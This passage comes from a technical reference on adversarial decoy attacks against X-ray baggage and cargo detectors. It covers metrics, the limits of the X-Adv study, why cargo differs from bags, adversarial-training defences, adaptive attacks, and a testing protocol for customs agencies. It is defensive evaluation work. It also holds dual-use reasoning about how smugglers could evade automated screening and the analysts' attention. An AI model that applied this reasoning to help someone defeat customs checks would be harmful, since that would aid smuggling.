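mAP can also make an attack look too mild. It depends on the order of the boxes, not on their actual confidence. If an attack halved the detector's confidence in every knife without changing the order, the score would stay at 100. A checkpoint that flagged only boxes above a fixed threshold might then flag nothing.

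All four kinds of item in the physical test were cutting tools, and mAP falls when a detector labels a folding knife as a utility knife. This mistake hardly matters at a checkpoint, because either label would stop the bag. Liu and colleagues mainly studied attacks that count as successful if the detector gives any wrong label, so some of the lost mAP points may come from bags that would have been searched anyway.

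The X-Adv experiment also included a version of the attack meant to make the detector treat prohibited items as background, which is closer to what a smuggler wants. The digital results for the two versions on OPIXray were as follows.

| Aim of the attack | mAP after the attack | Items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 23.05 | 1,274 |
| Item treated as background | 38.82 | 1,632 |

The attack that lowered mAP less caused 28% more misses. Liu and colleagues explain that attacks aimed at any wrong label produced more high-confidence false boxes, which lowered precision. They acknowledge that the other aim might be more meaningful in security screening. A buyer who compared detectors only by mAP under attack could therefore choose the one that misses more items.

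*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts a detector's errors into six types, including wrong labels, badly placed boxes, false alarms on background and outright misses. For each type, the software corrects those errors alone and measures how far the mAP rises. It needs only the detector's output, so a company could let outsiders analyse the results without revealing its model. A similar analysis of the 80 scans would show how much of the drop in mAP came from items that the detector failed to mark at all.

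The study does not report what would be the most useful number for a checkpoint, the share of bags with a prohibited item that raised no alarm at the threshold the checkpoint uses. Nor does it report the false alarm rate at the same threshold for harmless bags, with and without decoys, which would be needed alongside that number.

### The person at the screen

Liu and colleagues write that a real attacker would still struggle to get a prohibited item through, because "human inspectors still help with checking luggage". This is plausible, since the item should remain visible and the decoys add unfamiliar objects to the image. But no inspectors took part in the experiment, so it provides no evidence about how often they would notice the item or the decoys.

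Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared people and software in ordinary use in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*. They ran a detector on 33,819 bag images from airport checkpoints and compared its decisions with the inspectors', using an expert's review to judge who was right. By the expert's count, 8,627 images should have led to a rejection. The inspectors missed 840 of these that the software flagged, and the software missed 339 that the inspectors caught.

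The inspectors therefore found about 90% of the items without relying on the software. If an attack made the software miss everything, a checkpoint where people studied every image might still find about 90%. That figure is probably too high for weapons, since power banks made up 82% of what the inspectors rejected, while knives belonged to a group of rare items that made up 1.6%. The expert's tally also omits items that both the inspectors and the software missed, so the true rate could be lower for every kind of item.

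Huang and colleagues warn that inspectors who rely heavily on software may become less alert. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* uses a model of visual search to predict that people given an automated recommendation will stop looking sooner when a bag contains no target. If this is right, a decoy that makes the detector miss a threat could also shorten the officer's search. But the prediction is about bags that really are harmless, and nobody seems to have tested it with an attacked detector.

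Huang and colleagues describe one arrangement in which a person checks everything the software clears, and another in which the software's clearance is final. In the second arrangement, people would have seen only the 13,240 images the software flagged, and the other 20,579 would have gone through unseen. An attack that made the detector miss an item would let the bag through without a human check, whereas an attack that only added false boxes would send it to a person.

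### A commercial scanner without its software

Liu and colleagues tested their decoys in a commercial scanner, but they couldn't use its maker's detection software, which is a trade secret. They substituted Faster R-CNN, which they considered similar. The experiment shows that physical decoys can fool Faster R-CNN in images from a real scanner, but not whether they would fool the software sold with it. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say they successfully attacked "a commercial X-ray security inspection system".

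Research on traffic signs gives reason for caution about assuming that they would. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial car models against published attacks that hide a sign from a camera. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when the attacks were transferred to unfamiliar recognition models. On the cars, only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car had any effect, a success rate of 6.7%. However, the attacks that did work could be completely reliable, so some products were much more vulnerable than others.

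Wang and colleagues trace part of the difference to a design that the original researchers hadn't considered. Once one of these cars recognises a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, so an attack has to succeed every time the car might recognise the sign. If an attack works on 60% of independent recognition attempts, it will work on five in a row only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08).

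That explanation doesn't carry over directly to baggage, since a bag normally passes through the scanner once. A machine that images the bag from two angles would create a smaller obstacle of the same kind, because an attack with a 60% chance of succeeding in each view would have a 36% chance of succeeding in both if the views were independent. A product also contains processing steps that a research model lacks. Some of them may stop an attack by accident, but they could also introduce weaknesses, so the only way to find out how vulnerable a product is is to test it.

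### Disclosure and replication

The researchers gave their results and suggested defences to two companies that provide X-ray security inspection and to a user at an airport checkpoint. They encouraged the companies to attack their own detectors and retrain them, and advised the airport to pay attention to its use of human inspectors. The researchers' own defences, which they also tried in the physical setting, recovered part of the lost score. The paper doesn't report how the companies' software performed or what they changed.

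This was sensible, because only the companies could find out whether the problem affected their products. But customers and regulators learned nothing about the outcome. A customs agency considering a purchase could ask the vendor whether it has tested its software against physical decoys, and what the results were.

No other team appears to have published a replication, or a later physical attack on an X-ray detector, by the end of 2026. Government laboratories may have repeated the experiment privately, since they have the scanners and a reason to keep the results secret. The public evidence still comes from one team, which built the decoys, packed the bags and trained the detectors it attacked.

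## What changes between a bag and a shipping container

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a physical adversarial attack on a cargo detector. Liu and colleagues put their decoys through a baggage scanner, and the cargo images that Jaccard and colleagues called adversarial showed ordinary concealment. The gap is probably largely because cargo tests are hard to stage, and anyone who has run one may have kept the results private. The lack of published attacks is therefore weak evidence about how well cargo detectors would withstand them, and anyone applying the baggage results to cargo has to reason from the differences between the two settings.

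### A thousand cabin bags

| | Cabin bag | 40-foot container |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.063 m³ | 67.6 m³ |
| Outer material | Usually fabric or plastic | Steel |
| Views | One, several or full 3D | Usually one |
| Beam energy | Lower | Much higher |
| Contents | Mostly familiar belongings | Almost anything |
| Public images | More than a million in the largest collection | Very few |

Based on the volumes given by Rogers and colleagues, a container has room for about 1,070 cabin bags. Its long side has about 114 times the area of a bag's largest face, so there is far more image to search. The beam also passes through about nine times the depth of goods. A container scan is therefore like a scan of a wall of bags stacked nine deep, with everything in each stack overlapping.

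Cargo images are also coarser than baggage images. In the 2016 rail-scanner images, each pixel covered about 6 mm of the load horizontally, so a cabin bag 56 cm long would be about 93 pixels long. The whole bag would not count as a large object in the baggage tests by Cani and colleagues, where large objects had to cover more than 96 by 96 pixels.

Low resolution could help the detector by blurring the fine details of shape that a decoy might depend on, but it would also blur the item that the detector is meant to find. Nobody has measured which effect matters more.

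Beam energy changes what the image can show about materials. The rail scanner's source ran at 6 million volts, because X-rays need much more energy to get through a loaded steel container than through a suitcase. At the lower energies used for bags, absorption depends strongly on the chemical element, which helps the software colour the picture by material. At cargo energies, other processes dominate, and a material's attenuation changes little from one beam energy to another. Rogers and colleagues describe an early dual-energy cargo experiment in which the error in telling two of the four material groups apart reached 40% under the best conditions when the software judged each pixel by itself. The researchers who ran the experiment later called their approach unstable and hard to repeat in practice.

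A baggage detector can therefore use colours that are much less reliable in a cargo scan or, as in the grey 2016 images, missing. Without reliable colours, an attack that worked partly by changing them would be less effective, but a detector that relied on them would also be less accurate.

Bags also get more views than containers. In one baggage experiment that Rogers and colleagues review, combining several views raised the detection rate from 50% to 80% at the same false alarm rate of 50%, which is too high for a checkpoint. *Dual-view X-ray Detection* (2025) reported that a second view improved results for umbrellas, a difficult category, by up to 24.7%. Some airports now scan bags in three dimensions, although Xinhua reports that access to such scanners is uneven. The size of a container makes full 3D scanning difficult. Cargo scanners with several views exist, but Rogers and colleagues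 expect methods for combining views to do far worse on cargo than on bags because cargo scenes are much more complicated.

Containers also carry different goods. Jaccard and colleagues point out that most things people pack in luggage, such as clothes, are well catalogued, so software can learn what harmless contents look like. A container might hold pallets of retail goods, industrial equipment, furniture or bulk material. The useful visual clues differ too. Baggage researchers found that surface texture helped them little because bag scans have so little of it. A container of tyres or machinery can be full of texture, while a load of oil barrels looks almost uniform.

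### The same detector on bags and on cargo

*MFA-net* (Viriyasaranon, Chae and Choi, 2022) allows a rough comparison of the two settings. The researchers trained the same detector designs separately on SIXray, the subway baggage collection, and on a cargo collection they made themselves. The best design tested on both had a strict mAP of 58.0 on bags and 72.7 on cargo.

This doesn't mean cargo is easier. The researchers cropped small pieces out of large vehicle scans and digitally inserted one of four knives at random positions. Cropping removes most of the searching that makes a container difficult to screen, and the same four knives appeared in training and testing. The baggage images show real items in far greater variety.

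It is fairer to use the study to check whether a change that helps on bags also helps on cargo. The table gives the gain in strict mAP from adding parts to an existing detector.

| Change | Gain on bags | Gain on cargo |
|---|---|---|
| DOAM, for partly covered items, added to SSD300 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| MFA-net's three modules added to Faster R-CNN | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| MFA-net's three modules added to Cascade R-CNN | 5.5 | 2.5 |

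All three changes helped on both bags and cargo, but the size of the benefit on bags did not reliably predict its size on cargo. A buyer who had seen only the baggage results would have dismissed DOAM and expected far too much from the new modules. The artificial cargo images may explain some of the mismatch, since a detector that already scores well on four familiar knives has less room to improve. Still, if baggage tests can't predict the effect of a simple upgrade, they probably can't predict the effect of an attack.

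Viriyasaranon and colleagues didn't train a detector on bags and then run it on cargo, which would have been the most direct test. Baggage detectors already lose accuracy on unfamiliar baggage scanners, and moving from bags to containers is a much bigger change.

### Changing a picture and changing a load

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) is about malicious software, but its framework is general and can be used to reason about what a smuggler could do. It distinguishes the "problem space" of real things from the "feature space" of numbers that a model receives. A mapping φ turns the real things into numbers. For cargo, the real thing is a load z, the mapping is the scanner, and the numbers are the image x = φ(z).

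Somebody who can edit the image file looks for a change δ that makes the model err on x + δ. A smuggler can only make some change T to the load, and the scanner then produces

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for side effects, the changes to the image that nobody wanted but that come with altering a real object.

The weighted-sum model from the start of this reference shows how much side effects can cost. Each pixel has a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and an attacker with the file shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the helpful direction. Over a patch of 1,000 pixels, this lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5. A solid object darkens the whole patch. If darkening helps the attacker at 550 of the pixels and hurts at the other 450, the net effect is

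(550 − 450) × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05

or a tenth as much. A real object would darken the image by far more than 0.01, so it could still mislead the model, but an officer could then see it.

An attacker can't simply compute the ideal image and work backwards to a load, because the mapping from loads to images has no inverse. Many loads produce the same image, as with the two objects that together pass 40% of the beam. There are also many images that no load could produce. For example, no arrangement of goods inside a closed steel container could make a pixel as bright as open air.

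Adversarial concealment is still a milder problem in X-ray screening than in software, because the attenuation law predicts quite well how a change in the load will alter the image. A small edit to a program can have effects that are hard to predict.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a change to a real object can succeed only if some permitted change to the numbers representing it would succeed. Testers can therefore begin with digital attacks, which are easier to run than physical ones. If no change to the image that a load could produce would fool a detector, no physical object will either. In practice, testers can report only that a search found no such change, which doesn't prove that none exists. A successful digital attack also doesn't prove that anyone could build it, since someone editing the file can set every pixel independently, which isn't possible by rearranging cargo.

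### What a real load has to satisfy

The framework lists four kinds of constraint on a real attack, and all of them apply to a container. The attacker can make only certain changes, in this case adding, removing or rearranging goods. The changed object must still serve its purpose, which for a smuggler means that the hidden goods arrive undamaged and somebody can recover them. It must also look plausible to a person. Finally, the attack must still work after any automatic processing applied before the data reaches the model.

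Cargo images go through much of this kind of processing. The 2016 rail-scanner software deleted dark stripes left when the X-ray source misfired, rescaled the brightness of every pixel column and replaced stray pixels with the median of their neighbours. On mobile scanners, which drive past a stationary load, the row of sensors can wobble, and Rogers and colleagues report a method that corrected 70% of the resulting image error. Engineers designed these steps to clean up images, not to stop attacks, but the steps also change the input in ways an outsider would find hard to predict.

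Attacks on cargo detectors are also harder because a container's contents have far more time to shift before they are scanned. Decoys in the X-Adv experiment lost much of their effect when they moved inside the bag, and a container may travel for weeks by lorry, ship and train before anyone scans it. No published study has measured how much this movement would weaken an attack. In their survey of physical attacks, Wang and colleagues say more generally that an attack with strict requirements about its surroundings has limited practical value.

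A physical attack is also harder to make plausible in cargo than in luggage. According to the survey, such an attack needs to be "perceptible but not conspicuous". Travellers pack all kinds of odd things without having to list them, but a commercial load comes with a declaration, so even an innocent-looking object is suspicious if it doesn't belong with the declared goods.

Utpat and colleagues describe how Indian Customs automates part of this comparison. One model checks whether the load looks as uniform as its description implies. Another estimates the container's weight from the density of the declared goods and flags possible discrepancies. Utpat and colleagues report that officers using the system have found cosmetics among garments and cigarettes in cargo declared as air fresheners. These finds involved ordinary concealment, so they don't show how well the checks would withstand an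 adversarial attack. But a decoy computed to mislead one detector isn't designed to pass a weight check, a goods classifier and an officer's reading of the manifest, and it may well make the load look stranger in all three.

### Learning from failure

An attacker also has to guess which machine and software will examine the load, and these can vary within one country. According to the WTO case study, Lithuania's railway scanning posts used different proprietary systems that presented scan information in different ways. In the X-Adv experiment, attacks transferred between closely related models, but a smuggler cannot be sure of having a model that similar to the one in use.

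Each trial takes a real shipment, and even then the result is ambiguous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customs service scans one container in ten, and that its software flags 90% of scanned loads if an attack is useless and 10% if it works. Assume also that every flag leads to a search and that nothing else does. The container will then arrive without trouble

1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91%

of the time if the attack is useless, and 99% of the time if it works. A quiet arrival is therefore almost no evidence that the attack did anything. A seizure is also ambiguous, because the cause might have been a tip-off, a dog, a random check or an error in the paperwork.

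The customs service learns much more from a failed smuggling attempt than the smuggler does. Its officers get the decoy, the scan and the shipping documents, which developers can use to improve the detector. The smuggler loses the goods and may be arrested.

These constraints make an attack expensive and uncertain, but they don't rule it out. Smuggling organisations have money and ship repeatedly, so they can absorb some losses. A customs service also can't be sure the details of its software will stay secret, so it has reason to include white-box attacks in its tests.

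### What works against the customs service

Cargo images also create problems for defenders. Clutter and a single view give the software less evidence about each object than it would have in a bag. If an object is hard to recognise from one side, there is usually no second view to check. Some scans are also of poor quality. The WTO case study reports that Lithuanian analysts used to review these by hand to decide whether to ask for new ones, a job that the country's DIRVA system now helps with.

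When targets are rare, a customs service also might not notice if its detector stopped working well. If one image in 10,000 showed a certain kind of target, about three would pass through in an average month at Lithuania's 1,000 images a day. Software with a detection rate of 90% would find nothing in about one month in 15. If an attack or a new packing method halved the detection rate, it would find nothing in about one month in four. A month without finds would therefore be weak evidence that the detector had got worse, and even a year with half the usual number of finds could mean that fewer people were smuggling.

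DIRVA stores the results of physical inspections so that analysts can evaluate and retrain it. These results should help with false alarms, since they include every unnecessary search, but they can't help with misses, which leave no record.

Finally, cargo screening is under pressure to keep traffic moving. DIRVA ranks vehicles by risk score, and an analyst always makes the final decision. The value of this safeguard depends on how analysts divide their time. Suppose an analyst has 30 minutes for a train of 60 wagons and spends two minutes on each of the ten with the highest scores. The other 50 wagons get 12 seconds each. An attack that lowered a wagon's score would then also reduce the human attention it received, even though an analyst still made every decision. Random checks of low-scoring wagons would limit this effect but leave less time for high-scoring ones. The case study doesn't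 report how Lithuanian analysts divide their time.

### How much of the baggage evidence carries over

The basic vulnerability probably carries over from bags to containers. Cargo detectors belong to the same families of neural networks as baggage detectors, and both learn from images that obey the same attenuation law. Nothing about a container would make such a network immune to a shape that someone had computed to fool it.

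The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to cargo. Unknown software, long journeys and coarse images should all make an attack weaker than in the X-Adv experiment, but other differences could make it stronger. In the digital baggage tests, decoys hardly affected the score for laptops, which fill much of the picture, whereas a small item in a container fills almost none of it. A cargo detector may also start from a lower score, with less evidence to spare. These effects can't be reliably combined on paper, so the baggage figures don't give an agency a sound estimate for its own scanners.

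Findings about ordinary concealment should carry over better from bags to containers, at least in the direction of the effects, because hiding an item well doesn't require knowing which model a port uses. Ordinary concealment is therefore likely to be the more common threat for most customs services, and testing detectors on deliberately packed containers is more urgent than testing them on decoys.

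## Training detectors to resist decoy objects

A developer who can compute decoys can also train a detector on them, a method called adversarial training. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most effective known defence against adversarial attacks. Liu and colleagues tested it and two other defences against their own decoys, and recovered much of the accuracy their detectors had lost. Theirs seem to be the only published tests of defences against physical decoys in X-ray images. Most of the evidence on how such defences fail comes from ordinary photographs.

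### How adversarial training works

For a detector that draws boxes, the developer repeats the same few steps many thousands of times.

1. Take a batch of training images in which people have drawn boxes around the prohibited items.
2. Hold the detector fixed and compute the change to each image that raises its loss the most, within set limits.
3. Apply the changes but keep the original boxes. A knife beside a decoy is still a knife, and the decoy gets no box.
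4. Adjust the detector so that its loss on the changed images falls.
5. Take a new batch and compute new changes, because the old ones were aimed at a detector that has since changed.

In symbols, the developer looks for the settings θ that minimise

average over images of [ the largest L(x + δ, y; θ) that any allowed δ can produce ]

where x is an image, y its correct boxes, δ the change and L the loss. Ordinary training is the special case in which the only allowed change is none.

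The weighted-sum model from the start of this reference shows how adversarial training changes a detector. With its 10,000 small weights, an attacker can lower the score by 5 by shifting each pixel by only 0.01. The same shifts would lower the score by only 1 if the model relied on just 200 pixels, each with a weight of 0.5. Adversarial training pushes the model towards this second kind, which uses a few strong clues instead of thousands of weak ones. But the weak clues presumably helped on ordinary images, so a model that stops using them may be less accurate there.

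The second step makes the method slow. Liu and colleagues needed about 68 seconds on one graphics card to compute decoys for a batch of ten images. At that speed, one pass through their 4,537 training images would take nearly nine hours, and 100 passes, the most they allowed in ordinary training, would take about five weeks. Li and colleagues save time by using one calculation to improve both the attack and the detector, and by carrying each change over to the next step instead of starting over. With eight graphics cards, *PBCAT* took 38 to 48 hours to train a detector, compared with 26 to 34 hours for adversarial training on faint pixel changes alone.

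### What Liu and colleagues recovered

For the simplest of the three defences, which involved no computed attack, Liu and colleagues added one to four plain patches, roughly resembling decoys, to copies of the training images. They then trained the detector on equal numbers of patched and unpatched images. In a separate test, they used adversarial training with computed decoys. The table gives mAP scores for digital images from OPIXray and for scans of real bags.

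| Training | Digital, no decoys | Digital, decoys | Real scans, no decoys | Real scans, decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.06 | 23.05 | 91.35 | 33.16 |
| With added patches | 73.94 | 46.69 | 90.57 | 51.16 |
| With computed decoys | 73.49 | 53.47 | 91.12 | 59.15 |

The added patches recovered 46% of the lost score in the digital test and 31% in the real scans, and barely lowered the score when there were no decoys. That is a good result for a defence that takes so little effort to apply. The last row is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues used a modified version of SSD for it, while the first two rows are for DOAM. An undefended SSD scored 19.2 against digital decoys, so the gain may have been as large as 34 points, though some of it could have come from the modifications.

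They also trained the modified SSD on ordinary pixel attacks, which change every pixel slightly. It scored only about 20 against the decoys, much like the undefended version. A decoy changes a small part of the image a great deal, so this detector had been trained on the wrong kind of change. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) had similarly found that, for camera images, training on pixel attacks gave limited protection against patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition and stickers that fool sign recognition.

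Scores differed widely between items, which the averages don't show. In the real scans, the score for one kind of cutting tool was 3 with no defence, 37 with added patches and 18 with adversarial training. For another kind, it was 32 with added patches and 50 with adversarial training. The comparison is rough because the two defences used different detectors, but an agency worried about one item could easily choose the wrong defence by looking at the overall score.

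These tests may also have been fairly easy. The test decoys were different from the training decoys, but the same program had computed both. *LipSSD* (2026) warns that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on the attack's aim, its limits and the loss it uses, and so may not work against unfamiliar attacks. *TRACE*, a study of patch attacks on photographs, likewise reports that conventional adversarial training often overfits to specific patches. In the real scans, the undefended detectors' scores are identical to those in the original experiment, which suggests that Liu and colleagues reused the same 80 images. If so, nobody had designed those decoys to beat the defended detectors.

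### Ranking well and deciding badly

The third defence left the detector unchanged and added a classifier to spot attacked images. Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on images attacked by an older method and tested it on their own decoys. Its accuracy was only 57% to 77%, and they conclude that it failed to generalise. But its area under the curve (AUC) was high, between 96.5% and 98.9%.

AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Accuracy also depends on the threshold above which the classifier labels an image as attacked.

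Suppose clean images score between 0.01 and 0.05, and images with the unfamiliar decoys between 0.10 and 0.40. Every attacked image outranks every clean one, so the AUC is 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the classifier calls everything clean, and if half the images are attacked, its accuracy is 50%. A threshold of 0.08 would make it perfect. (The error could also run the other way, with the classifier calling too many clean images attacked. Liu and colleagues don't report which it was.)

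Their conclusion therefore seems too pessimistic. An agency can choose a better threshold without examples of a new attack, by running the classifier on its own harmless images and setting the threshold so that, say, 1% of them raise an alarm. If the scores for clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, the reported AUCs imply that the classifier would then catch roughly 60% to 80% of the attacked images. That assumption may not hold, but measuring the real figure would be easy.

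Computed decoys are so rare that even with a 1% false alarm rate, nearly every alarm would be wrong. An opponent can also try to fool the classifier and the detector together. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) respond with adversarial training of the detector, using examples computed to fool both models at once.

### Newer defences for photographs

Three more recent studies show how adversarial training can be improved, but none of them used X-rays.

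| Study | Images | Attacks | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Adv | X-rays of bags | Solid decoys | Scans of real bags |
| *PBCAT* | Photographs and rendered scenes | Patches and patterned clothing | Four videos |
| *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* | Photographs | Digital changes to the whole image | None |
| InsCAT | Photographs and rendered street scenes | Patterned clothing | Printed garments |

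Li and colleagues train a detector on images altered in two ways. They put a strong adversarial patch on the parts of each object where the detector is most sensitive, and they add faint computed noise to the whole image. They then test whether the detector can still find people hidden by adversarial patches or patterned clothing. The undefended Faster R-CNN scored 37.3 against a patch and 0.2 and 0.3 against two kinds of clothing. Their training raised these scores to 77.6, 60.2 and 56.4. The detector's score on ordinary photographs of people fell only from 96.2 to 95.4.

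Training on either patches or noise alone was unreliable. When Li and colleagues trained the detector on square patches without the noise, it scored 35.4 against a patch attack, slightly worse than with no defence. Training on noise alone helped Faster R-CNN a good deal but lowered the score of another detector, FCOS, against patches from 53.9 to 29.9. Doubling the width of the training patches lowered the score against patches from 78.3 to 63.4, perhaps because the larger patches covered too much of the object for the detector to learn from it.

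It isn't safe to assume that attacks on X-ray detectors get weaker in the physical world. In the X-Adv experiment, real decoys in their planned positions did as much damage on average as digital ones. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because physical attacks are usually weaker, which may be fair for clothing, since it creases and catches the light.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) asked which attacks developers should train detectors on. They retrained YOLOv3, a predecessor of YOLOv8, on images from several attacks. OSFD disrupts both the detector's boxes and its labels, while EBAD mainly causes wrong labels. The table shows mAP, with EBAD at its strongest setting.

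| Retrained on | No attack | OSFD | EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

The detector trained on the mixture did nearly as well against each attack as the detector trained on that attack alone. A screening agency could similarly train on decoys that cause misses as well as decoys that cause wrong labels or false boxes. Winter and colleagues also found that adding ordinary images to the attacked ones reduced robustness far more than it improved performance on ordinary photographs. When only a quarter of the images were attacked, one detector's score against OSFD fell from 53 to 23, while its score on ordinary photographs rose by about 2 points. Liu and colleagues had used equal shares of patched and ordinary images, so a larger share of patched images might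 have made their detector more robust.

In the benchmark, retraining YOLOv3 on ordinary photographs similar to the test images was enough to raise its score against a weaker version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. A developer who compared a defended detector only with the original would have wrongly credited the defence with this improvement.

Adversarial training can also cause false detections. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* that if attack patterns always appear on people during training, the detector may learn to treat the pattern itself as a sign of a person. With one version of adversarial training, 46.9% of images showing only the pattern caused a false detection. Their own method, InsCAT, which also shows the detector patterns without people and trains it to distinguish patterns from people, cut the rate to 7.3%.

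This problem could take a different form in X-ray screening, where the decoy lies beside the item instead of on it. A box drawn around the decoy would count as an error in training, which should make the detector somewhat less likely to mark decoys. But every image in the training set that Liu and colleagues built contains at least one prohibited item. If decoys are added only to these images, the detector has no examples of a decoy in a harmless bag and could learn to treat an odd object as a sign that a knife is nearby. Adding decoys to harmless images too would remedy this.

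### An opponent who knows the defence

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. Winter and colleagues tested an older attack computed for one implementation of YOLOv3, where it cut mAP from 78.7 to 1.9. Against another, undefended implementation of the same design, it cut mAP only from 75.8 to 59.5. In another case, resizing the attacked images back to their original dimensions raised a detector's score from 13 to 67. A vendor that tested its product with attack images made for another detector might see similar results and conclude that the product was robust.

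The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of it. *PBCAT* tested ten defences that do not use adversarial training, including some that filter the image or smooth the detector's internal signals. None scored above 6 against adaptive versions of the clothing attacks.

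In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that designing such attacks could not be automated. Even if AI can now do much of that work, testing against a fixed set of attack images is no substitute for a fresh attempt to break each defence.

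The published results for adversarial training may be optimistic for the same reason. Winter and colleagues appear to have tested their retrained detectors on attack images computed for the original ones. The 68.9 in the last row of their table is therefore probably higher than the detector would score on attack images computed for the retrained version.

A smuggler is unlikely to know a port's software that well. In most of the pairings that *PBCAT* tested, an attack computed for another detector did less harm than one computed for the target. Keeping the software secret therefore seems to offer some protection, but an agency should know how its detector would perform if an attacker knew the software.

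### When a defence isn't worth having

Apostol Vassilev of NIST said in a 2025 presentation that organisations can't maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time and have to choose their priorities. *KDAT* (2025) also describes this trade-off in most defences for detectors, and proposes a defence meant to avoid it. The loss in accuracy was less than a point for *PBCAT* on photographs of people, but 7 points for the YOLOv3 trained only on strong EBAD images.

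Tests on ordinary images may also miss some of the drawbacks of this training. *ARMOR* (2026) trains detectors to find cars in aerial photographs when there are few examples to learn from. In a physical test with a printed patch on a car roof, the defended detector still gave the car a confidence score of 75%, while the undefended one gave it 1%. But on motion-blurred images with no attack, the defended detector did worse than undefended detectors, because its training had made it depend on features of the car that the blur altered. A defended X-ray detector might have the same problem with images from a new scanner.

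Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many smugglers use decoys. Suppose an undefended detector finds 90% of ordinary hidden items and 30% of those with decoys, while a defended one finds 88% and 60%. If a share a of smuggled loads contains decoys, the two find equal numbers when

90(1 − a) + 30a = 88(1 − a) + 60a

which gives a = 2/32, or about 6%. Below that share, the defended detector misses more goods overall. (These numbers are invented.) An agency might still prefer it, because smugglers who learned that decoys worked would use them more often. But with no confirmed cases of decoys in cargo, a defence that costs several points of ordinary detection is hard to justify, while one as cheap as the added patches probably isn't.

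False alarms need the same scrutiny. At a post that scans 1,000 harmless loads a day, raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% adds ten inspections a day, whether or not anyone packs a decoy. None of the mAP scores above would show this increase in false alarms.

### A test for a screening agency

An agency could get most of what it needs from six sets of scans.

| | Nothing added | Ordinary objects added | Decoys added |
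|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless load | Usual false alarm rate | False alarms from clutter | False alarms from decoys |
| Load with a target | Usual detection rate | Misses from clutter | Misses from decoys |

The X-Adv bag scans lacked the control shown in the middle column. Testers should scan each load in all three conditions without disturbing its other contents, then repeat some of the scans after moving the load around as transport would.

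Before testing, the agency should write down what it assumes an attacker knows and can change. The vendor should then hand over the finished system, including any image processing and the alarm threshold that officers will use, and make no further changes. A team independent of the vendor attacks the system with full access to it, then again without access. Comparing the two results shows how much protection secrecy adds.

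The team can begin with digital attacks limited to changes that a real load could produce. It should check that its tools work, for instance by removing the limits. If an attack that can change the whole image still can't fool the detector, the attack is probably faulty. The team then repeats the most successful attacks in a smaller test with real objects and the agency's own scanners. Some of the decoys should come from a method that the vendor didn't use in training.

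The main results should be the detection rate and false alarm rate at the chosen threshold, both overall and for each kind of target and load. Two further measures from the benchmark by Winter and colleagues help explain a poor result. One is average precision with all kinds of item merged into one class, so that mistaking one knife for another doesn't count as an error. The other is the share of real items that the detector both finds and labels correctly.

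When testers try several attacks, they should count a load as missed if any of them succeeds, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. Suppose two attacks each defeat the detector on 30 out of 100 loads, with no overlap. The detection rate is 70% against either attack alone, but 40% against an attacker who can choose between them for each load.

To judge the defence itself, the agency needs a second detector that the vendor has trained for equally long on the same loads without decoys. The agency should also test both detectors on loads that people have packed to hide the target in ordinary ways, and on images from every type of scanner in use. With 200 target loads, a measured detection rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between products will mean little. Harmless scans are easier to collect, and a few thousand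 from daily traffic would give a usable estimate of the false alarm rate for loads without decoys.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a useless defence can pass every item on the paper's checklist, and that some of the strongest defences fail some items. The same is true of this procedure, so the attackers need time to depart from it when they notice something odd. They also need to attack the system again whenever the vendor updates the model or the agency changes the threshold, because the earlier attacks were designed for a system no longer in use.

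## Adding a different kind of scan: muon imaging and independent checks

Adversarial training can make a detector harder to fool, but the detector still relies on an X-ray image alone. A customs service can add a second source of evidence, such as muon imaging. *From Simulation to Real Scans*, the August 2026 study of maritime cargo, tested software that reads muon images. The muon scanner comes from SilentBorder, an EU-funded project to develop this kind of scanning for border inspection.

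### How muons form an image

Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and produce muons, which resemble heavy electrons and can pass through several metres of dense material. The SilentBorder scanner has sensor panels above, below and on both sides of the cargo. They record where each muon crosses them, which gives its path before and after the load. Inside the load, atomic nuclei deflect the muon slightly, many times over. Leaving out a small correction, the typical total deflection is

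θ = (13.6 / p) · √(x / X₀)

where θ is the angle in radians, p the muon's momentum in the units physicists use (MeV/c), and x the thickness of the material. X₀ is the material's radiation length, which is shorter for dense materials made of heavy elements. A muon with a momentum of 3,000 that crosses one radiation length typically bends by about 0.0045 radians, or a quarter of a degree.

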